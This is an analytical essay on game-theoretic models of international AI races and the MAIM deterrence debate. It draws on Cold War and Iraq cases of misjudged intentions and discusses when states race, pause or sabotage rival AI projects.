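*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race that several later models extend. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals, which ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

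Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Let e be how much a team prefers winning to losing when the race ends safely, and let µ be how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding the winner. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also raises the risk of disaster by the same amount in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop lowering safety when se/µ = 1/2, or s = µ/(2e). If µ and e are both 1, they settle at a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. If µ is still 1 but e is only 0.5, they take no risks.

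This model represents goals only through e, which doesn't distinguish fear from ambition. A government that wants new medicines might have a low e, because it could buy them from the winner. A government that wants to dominate its neighbours would have a high e, but so would one that merely expects the winner to dominate it.

### Why knowing more can raise or lower the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases. When capabilities are unknown, no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When they are private, each team knows only its own, and when they are public, every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas imply for two teams.

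| Capabilities | Skill matters a lot and enmity is high (µ = 2, e = 1) | Skill matters little and enmity is moderate (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0% | 50% |
| Private | 33% | 78% |
| Public | 42% | 67% |

The middle column fits the paper's best-known claim, that the danger grows as teams know more. With private information, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often. The right-hand column shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues noted in the paper but left out of the abstract. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

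Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found a more important qualification in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. In the 2023 model, two states compete, and each wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where lead is its score minus its rival's and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m approaches infinity, luck disappears and the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

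Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that unknown capabilities are never more dangerous than private ones, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to take the risk of rushing. Public information is more dangerous than private information when enmity and the decisiveness of the race, m, are both high, and safer when decisiveness is lower. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the switch came at an m of 6, where a state with a lead of 0.5 would win about 95 percent of the time.

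Two opposite effects explain the switch. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart can relax, but states that find they are level are tempted to cut corners. That temptation is strong only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, so evenly matched states quickly become more careful as luck becomes more important. When capabilities are secret, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they assume they are behind, and these states become careful more slowly.

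Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear what extra effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which could also explain the spending and secrecy.

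In the model, whether the United States and China should reveal their capabilities depends on m, which nobody has measured for AI, and on what governments believe m to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can therefore add to the risk. They also find more danger when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

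### A race that is a prisoner's dilemma

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a simpler choice for two countries. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

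In an invented example, arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2 and the shared cost is 1. If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, it arrives first 75 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1, or 7. The table shows the expected payoffs, with state A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B: baseline | B: accelerated |
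|---|---|---|
| **A: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B keeps to the baseline, A gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If B accelerates, A gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. A therefore does better by accelerating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both accelerate and get 5, although both would have had 6 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the game is a dilemma when

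(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c

where W is the value of arriving first, L the value of arriving second, x the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one, and c the shared cost. Here the left-hand side is 0.25 × 8, or 2, which is more than 1.

### The same race with a different goal

Now suppose that both states care mainly about not falling far behind, so that arriving first is worth only 4. Nothing else changes.

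| | B: baseline | B: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **A: baseline** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A: accelerated** | 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps to the baseline, A now prefers to do the same, because 3 is more than 2.5. If B accelerates, A still prefers to accelerate, because 2 is more than 1.5. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both states keep to the baseline and one where both accelerate, and both states prefer the first. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The remaining difficulty is that each state has to trust the other to keep to the baseline.

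If country A wants parity and country B wants to win, B accelerates whatever A does, so A accelerates to keep up. An outside observer would see both countries racing and could not tell which had wanted to race.

A, as a player in the game, faces the same difficulty. Suppose it wants parity and assigns probability q to B wanting to win. B will accelerate if it wants to win, and hold back if it wants parity and trusts A. Holding back is worth 1.5q + 3(1 − q) to A, and accelerating is worth 2q + 2.5(1 − q), so A should hold back only if q is below one half. If two parity-seeking states each put q at 60 percent, both will race, even if they agree about the technology, the danger and each other's strength, because each is wrong about what the other wants.

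This threshold resembles the one in the choice between firmness and restraint, but here B's move also depends on what B thinks of A. In the coordination game, A needs only good evidence that B will hold back in order to hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, such evidence would make acceleration more rewarding for A (7 instead of 5), so an agreement would need penalties for cheating.

### Interim benefits and shared risks

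Countries benefit from AI before AGI arrives, which may take years. Abraham and colleagues include these benefits in a version of the game with many rounds, in which each country keeps the same pace until AGI arrives. In the original dilemma, a country gains 1 by accelerating while its rival holds back. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint becomes stable once each country gets just over 0.11 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be more than 1.

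Interim benefits can also favour acceleration. In the coordination game with a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, restraint breaks down if a lone accelerator earns about 0.06 more per round than it would by holding back. This case is probably closer to the current situation, since companies can win customers by releasing strong models early.

If countries can change pace between rounds, each can threaten to race permanently once the other cheats. With the dilemma's numbers and no interim benefits, a country that cheats gains 1 if AGI arrives in that round and loses 1 if it doesn't, because both countries race from then on. The threat deters cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in that round is below 50%, so it fails when AGI seems close. It also depends on each country noticing when the other speeds up.

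Repeated rounds don't support restraint in every model, so a long rivalry won't necessarily lead two states to cooperate. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players whose policies include sabotage. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. When the model also includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, conditions can emerge for them to cooperate by supporting nonproliferation.

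Shared risk favours cooperation more consistently. In the example above, raising the shared cost from 1 to 1.5 would let a parity-seeking A hold back whenever q is below two-thirds, rather than only when it is below one half. If the cost were above 2, even two states that wanted to win would hold back, provided each expected the other to.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, gives a simple version of this condition. If winning is worth W and a disaster does harm D, two states that have both stopped have no reason to restart once the chance of disaster is above W / (W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. The harm a state would suffer by losing matters only when it doubts that its rival has stopped, because it can't lose the race to a rival that has. A pause between two security seekers, for whom W is small, would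 therefore depend almost entirely on verification.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a pause in the development of superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where small leads count for a lot, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | What the states do |
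|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses only if it expects the other to |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever the other does |

If losing is less disastrous (a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1), the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is well ahead may pause while the state behind it races in the hope of overtaking.

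Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, so a pause may be closer to states' self-interest than critics assume. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, and summits and safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. It shows that researchers and the public are worried, but since January 2025 American policy documents have put dominance first. A government may estimate the cost to be much lower than its voters do.

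### When the goal itself is secret

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the hidden information is a state's goal. State A is about to gain an overwhelming lead through AI. Only A knows whether it is aggressive and would gain from using that lead against state B, or restrained and would gain nothing. A can send a signal before B decides whether to start a preventive war.

Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war and that an aggressive A would gain 50 by exploiting its lead. A promises not to exploit the lead and stakes something that it will lose if it breaks the promise. If the stake is 30, an aggressive A makes the promise, avoids the war, and then breaks the promise for a net gain of 20. If the stake is 60, A makes and keeps the promise whether or not it is aggressive, so B is safe but still has not learned what A wants.

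Patell and Guest show that in this basic game no stake, however large, separates the two types, because an aggressive A would always rather imitate a restrained one than be attacked. An upfront payment doesn't separate them either, since an aggressive A would make it too. The exception is an aggressive A that would rather fight now than leave its lead unused. Otherwise, whether A is sincere should matter less to B than whether A could profit from breaking its promise. A also has to find a stake worth more than an overwhelming lead.

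### What the models leave out

The models' results depend on assumed payoffs, as the change from 10 to 4 shows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race in which decisive defeat by a rival is as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. It adds that a more realistic ranking could make racing somewhat more tempting, particularly when the risk of disaster is low.

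Most of the models also leave out uncertainty about goals. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary what states know about capabilities, but assume that both players know the level of enmity. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information about payoffs and risks and judge it in the same way, and they leave private information and differing perceptions to later work. Roussel and colleagues leave out differing beliefs about the cost of catastrophe. But a trailing state's behavior can depend on how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that misjudged the trailing state's hostility would therefore misjudge the danger.

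Few of the models include companies, although companies do most AI development. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) make firms the players. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. If that describes the real market, two governments that had convinced each other they wanted only parity would still have to slow down their own companies.

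## Past cases of misjudged intentions

Game theorists can assume a probability that a rival is hostile, but governments have to estimate it from meetings, photographs, speeches and guesses. Where archives have opened, historians can check how governments made these estimates and sometimes whether they were right.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and Reagan's second administration facing Mikhail Gorbachev from 1985 to 1988. It examines whether these observers relied on the adversary's military strength, on actions that involved risk or sacrifice, such as invading a country or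 signing a treaty, or on whatever each of them found convincing. Yarhi-Milo drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

Intelligence agencies mostly judged an adversary's intentions by its weapons. In the late 1970s, American agencies expected Soviet policy to become more aggressive as Soviet forces grew, and the agencies that thought those forces weaker also thought Soviet aims more moderate. In the 1930s, the British Chiefs of Staff assumed that Germany would not fight until its army was ready, and in April 1938 they thought it would not be ready before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo argues that agencies spend most of their effort tracking military equipment and so use that expertise to judge motives. Their reasoning was sometimes circular, because American analysts assumed certain Soviet intentions when estimating Soviet forces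 and then inferred intentions from those estimates.

Leaders paid more attention to behaviour and to their own impressions, and they disagreed with one another. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought Soviet interventions in Africa were part of a grand design, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was just taking opportunities. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind, partly because he believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

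These findings fit poorly with the theory of costly signals. Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in missiles and withdrew his army from Afghanistan, which are among the costliest signals of reassurance a state can send. They helped to reassure Reagan, but so did his liking for Gorbachev and small favours such as exit permits for people whose names he had passed on. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not change his mind. Some costly acts did change some minds, so Yarhi-Milo does not reject the theory, but a government sending such a signal cannot count on its rival to notice or believe it.

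Her study does not test who was right, and it covers only observers in Western democracies. The British chiefs also had some reason to stick to counting, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs faster than the United States. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, that in 1960 the US Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's estimate was in between. All three estimates were too high. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and by then the United States was well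 ahead.

Soviet secrecy caused much of the American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers, and Nikita Khrushchev made it worse by announcing in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The US Air Force also stood to gain a larger budget if the threat looked larger. But Bird and Bird think the underlying problem was having to prove a negative. One photograph could show that a missile site existed, but ruling out others required pictures of every likely location. Satellites began to supply these pictures in August 1960, when the first fully successful one returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. The following spring, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the West that Khrushchev was bluffing.

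Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50 launchers. In its dissent, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), it argued partly that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. This was a poor inference, because Khrushchev had very few missiles and was exaggerating their number to make his threats over Berlin work. The other agencies lowered their estimates but still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They were right about that, since the Soviet Union had more than a thousand by the end of the decade.

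The United States responded to the first Soviet successes by starting or speeding up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once. A draft paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, though the CIA had its own reputation to defend. Khrushchev's bluff left him competing with a larger American arsenal, and it collapsed just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak.

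### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The missile gap was a false alarm, but Western governments worried too little about Soviet biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. President Nixon had already given up the American programme, partly because his advisers thought these weapons had little military use. Many Western officials assumed that Soviet leaders would agree and so have no strong reason to cheat.

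Instead, the Soviet government expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, and they developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The convention had no inspection system, and a fermenter for growing vaccine bacteria looks much like one for growing anthrax.

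One warning came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American agencies suspected a leak from a weapons facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States and Britain then pressed Gorbachev in private because they wanted his cooperation on many other issues. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

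Even this violation does not show what Soviet leaders wanted. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, said he had believed the United States was hiding a programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them abandoned or converted. This mistaken fear may have helped to sustain the Soviet programme. But Soviet scientists and officers also gained money and status from the work, and Alibek had reason to present his past in a good light.

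### Able Archer, 1983

Historians still disagree about whether anyone badly misjudged Able Archer, an annual exercise in which NATO staffs rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, when relations between the superpowers were bad and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe. In the popular account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

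Most of the evidence that Soviet leaders feared an imminent attack comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered telegrams suggesting that the countdown to a nuclear war might have begun. He traced the alarm to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project for detecting preparations for a surprise attack. In 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, but in 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The board conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

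In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles uses archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that Moscow was never close to war. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its managers did not settle on a final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, dealt mostly with domestic business at its next two meetings. Gorbachev, a member, later said the exercise never came to his attention.

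Miles has the better case because he uses several kinds of evidence, while the opposing view relies largely on one man's memory. However, scholars still have no general access to the KGB's archives, and retired officials may not want to admit that they panicked. Soviet leaders could also have feared an accident even if they thought a deliberate attack unlikely.

A clearer misjudgement came two months earlier, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The head of the KGB's foreign intelligence said privately that the Soviets had been absolutely convinced it was a spy plane. In Live Science's *Able Archer* (2022), the historian Taylor Downing says that Reagan could not believe the Soviets had mistaken the plane's identity, and that some in Washington demanded military retaliation. Downing has also argued that Able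 Archer itself brought the world to the brink of nuclear war, which Miles disputes.

The belief that Moscow was frightened may have done some good, even if it was exaggerated. A week after the Able Archer exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, though he did not mention the exercise.

### Iraq before 2003

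In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, starting a war that killed well over a hundred thousand people. American investigators then found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons in 1991, without inspectors present or records good enough to prove it later.

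Iraq had denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons, so few foreigners believed its later denials, which were true. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond. By his account, Iraq was using doubt as a deterrent, much as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of ambiguity. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records, argues that Iraq was not deliberately bluffing. In her account, Iraqi leaders feared that admitting old lies would bring more punishment, and their subordinates did not always follow orders to cooperate.

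Saddam misjudged the United States too. He expected France and Russia to restrain it, and thought it would probably limit any attack to air strikes. After he let inspectors return in November 2002, they found no stockpiles, but many American officials took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. In some of the game models, an innocent state can clear itself by allowing inspections, but Iraq could not show that it had already destroyed its weapons.

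### Hidden programmes and preventive war

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses Iraq to illustrate why a state might start a preventive war without good evidence. If everyone could see a state begin to arm, the threat of attack would deter it and peace would hold. But if a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion alone.

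A simplified game with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose state A would lose 10 by fighting a preventive war and 40 if state B armed, and A's spies would probably miss a secret programme. If they find nothing, A gains from attacking only if it thinks the chance that B is arming is above one in four. B would be tempted to arm if A never attacked, but arming would waste its money if A always did. In equilibrium, B arms just often enough to keep A's suspicion at one in four, and A sometimes attacks. Three-quarters of the attacks A makes without evidence therefore come when B is not arming.

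If better weapons cut the cost of the war to 4, A is willing to attack when it sees only a one-in-ten chance that B is arming. B then arms less often, and nine in ten of A's attacks without evidence hit B when it is not arming. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming.

In this game, A is unsure whether B is arming but already knows that an armed B would harm it. Uncertainty about goals may be less dangerous. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state shares its interests. If the declining state trusted every friendly gesture, a hostile rising state would make such gestures to be left alone. Limited containment makes faking less rewarding, so a rising state that still cooperates is more likely to be sincere. In the model, this is enough to prevent war even when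 power is shifting quickly, unless the declining state knows that the two states' goals conflict. American officials in 2003 thought they knew that Iraq's goals conflicted with their own. If the model applied to AI, moderate chip controls could make Chinese cooperation more believable, though China might also take them as proof of American hostility.

### How far the cases resemble AI

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the past programme most similar to AI, mainly because its equipment had civilian uses and outsiders could not count its weapons.

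| | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet biological weapons | Iraqi weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the equipment have civilian uses? | Partly, for space launches | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Could outsiders count the weapons? | Yes, once satellites were working | No | Only what Iraq showed them | They can count some chips, but not copies of models |
| Who ran the work? | The state | The state, behind a civilian front | The state | Mostly private companies |
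| What settled the question? | Satellites and a spy | Defectors | Invasion | Nothing yet |

Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies counted what missiles they could and inferred intentions from the total. They will probably do the same with AI by counting chips and data centres. Those counts would be worse evidence of intentions than missile counts were, because a data centre has far more uses than an ICBM.

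Analysts could also make worst-case inferences about AI. An analyst who expects a secret Chinese AGI project might treat a lack of evidence as proof of good security, as American officials did with Iraq. A state that had stopped such a project would find this even harder to prove than Iraq did, because its engineers could have kept a hidden copy of the model.

Satellite photographs settled the debate over the missile gap because, by 1961, analysts could compare suspected sites with the launch pads at the Soviet test range. Analysts have no known example of AGI to compare a model with, and no agreed definition, so two governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was AGI.

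Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, stayed secret for about fifteen years because the state controlled everyone who worked there. AI companies lose staff and ideas to competitors, so a large secret AI project would probably leak sooner, at least in the United States. But a leak about a company's plans would not show what its government wanted.

The logic of preventive war applies to AI only if a hidden project could produce a sudden and lasting advantage. Burdette and Demelash think states would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The Iraq War loosely fits this pattern, since the United States fought to keep a much weaker state from having the kind of weapons the United States already had.

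### Cases chosen because something went wrong

Historians study these four cases because somebody made a serious mistake, or seemed to. Few people write books about correct judgements of a rival's intentions. The cases therefore show how misjudgements happen but not how often, so a government could not use them to estimate the chance that its view of a rival is wrong.

The same archives also contain correct judgements. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He was right, though later writers often describe him as paranoid. Miles quotes the remark as background to a dispute about a war scare, and it would probably have attracted little notice otherwise.

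Officials can also draw opposite lessons from these cases. One who remembers Iraq may give a rival's laboratory the benefit of the doubt, while one who remembers Biopreparat may assume that its vaccine work is a cover for weapons. Because there are so few cases, new evidence about one can change the overall conclusion. For example, someone who used Able Archer in 2015 to show how easily a frightened state might strike first would have had to reconsider in 2020.

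## The debate over attacking a rival's AI projects

A state could try to wreck a rival's AI project that it fears. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should plan for this openly and turn it into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang placed the newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI war". Critics replied within weeks, and much of the debate since has been about whether a government could tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development.

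### How MAIM is supposed to work

Suppose state B is close to building superintelligence. State A and everyone else are in danger if B loses control of it, but A is also in danger if B keeps control, because B could use it to invent weapons that put A at B's mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that A will disable the project before either can happen. B can foresee this, and A knows that its own project is just as exposed, so neither should try to build superintelligence. They think this already describes the United States and China, because large AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage.

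They rank the possible attacks by severity, so that a state can start with the mildest. The first two columns below follow their account, and the third adds a way the target might misread each attack.

| Step | Examples | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones | The spies want to copy the technology |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run, making chips fail more often | The fault is an ordinary bug |
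| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power, deleting code | A general cyberwar has begun |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power station | An invasion or a larger strike will follow |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | The attacker wants to destroy the state |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that missiles would probably be unnecessary and that the target could do little to protect itself. Putting the largest data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

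The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a state that attacks will be destroyed in return. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want each side to explain in advance how it would escalate, so that a cyberattack on a data centre doesn't look like the start of a general war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable. Better cyberweapons would make missiles less tempting, and chip controls would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and reckless governments.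 Inspections would let states spare data centres that only serve consumers. An AI inspector might one day read a project's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades and hope that fear of sabotage will push states towards verification.

### Why goals still matter

At first sight, MAIM makes a rival's goals irrelevant, because if a state finds the capability alone intolerable, it has no need to ask what its rival wants it for. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, points out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Hendrycks wrote the reply with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, and Schmidt and Wang did not sign it.

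But A would have to act before B has the capability, when B has only a large data centre and a plan. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve sabotage for "destabilizing" projects, and their main example is a bid for dominance. The computers in B's data centre could be training a better chatbot or running an automated research programme meant to outpace every rival. To tell which, A has to judge what B intends to do next.

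A would also need to know B's goals to predict how B would respond to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project despite warnings, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". That inference is unsafe because a security seeker also has good reason to harden its project if foreign hackers keep ruining its training runs. A can therefore learn little about B's goals from hardening.

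B also has to infer A's goals, since it will stop only if it expects the sabotage to stop as well. Covert sabotage makes this difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. This helps A, but if B blames a bug for the damage, it learns nothing about A's limits. If B finds the intrusion, it may wonder what else A has planted.

### Detecting a bid for dominance

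Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the United States and China could not watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms matter too, and American officials said the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised them with its R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to report. More than a dozen laboratories, some with several sites, may be working on advanced models in the United States and Europe alone. Spying could also cause a crisis, because an agent checking on a project looks much like one stealing from it.

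Arnold worries that the United States could err in either direction. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project. Or American spies might miss a new model design and let China win the race.

Even a good warning system would produce many false alarms, because bids for dominance are presumably rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of large AI projects are such bids. An indicator catches 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, the results would be:

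| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids for dominance | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ordinary projects | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged projects, or about 16 percent, are bids for dominance. An analyst who knows that the indicator flags nine in ten such bids could easily think that 90 percent of flagged projects are bids for dominance.

A second, equally accurate indicator would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. About 62 percent of the projects flagged by both would be bids for dominance, although A would now miss nearly one bid in five. In practice the errors would often be related. A country building a national cloud service would buy a lot of chips and electricity, and might trigger both indicators. A state making a real bid would also try to hide it. If concealment cut the share of bids that the first indicator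 detects from 90 to 50 percent, only about 9 percent of the projects it flagged would be bids.

Whether a 16 percent chance justifies action depends on the stakes. In the earlier choice between firmness and restraint, the threshold for firmness was 38 percent, so one flag would not be enough. But the threshold fell to about 5 percent for leaders who considered only the danger of B's permanent dominance. Those leaders would act on one flag, and would therefore act against more than five ordinary projects for every real bid.

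### Where to draw the line

A clear redline might make detection easier. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the redline, and others must be able to monitor the redline and explain it clearly. The threatening state must have both the means and the will to act. The threatened losses must exceed the gain, and the target must respond to losses and gains.

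Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is its redline. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Progress towards it is also gradual, so a company could use salami tactics, handing a little more of its research to AI each month. A developer can add abilities after training and might not know beforehand what its next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would know even less.

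He also finds the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspectors, but A cannot make a precise threat until inspectors have told it which of B's projects are dangerous. A could instead threaten something else, such as B's ordinary data centres, but then it would be using blackmail to obtain information.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasters expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If those forecasts proved wrong, inspections could help states agree on an earlier threshold. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and although it is unclear how destructive that would have to be, no rival has tested the threat by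 taking down the US power grid. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

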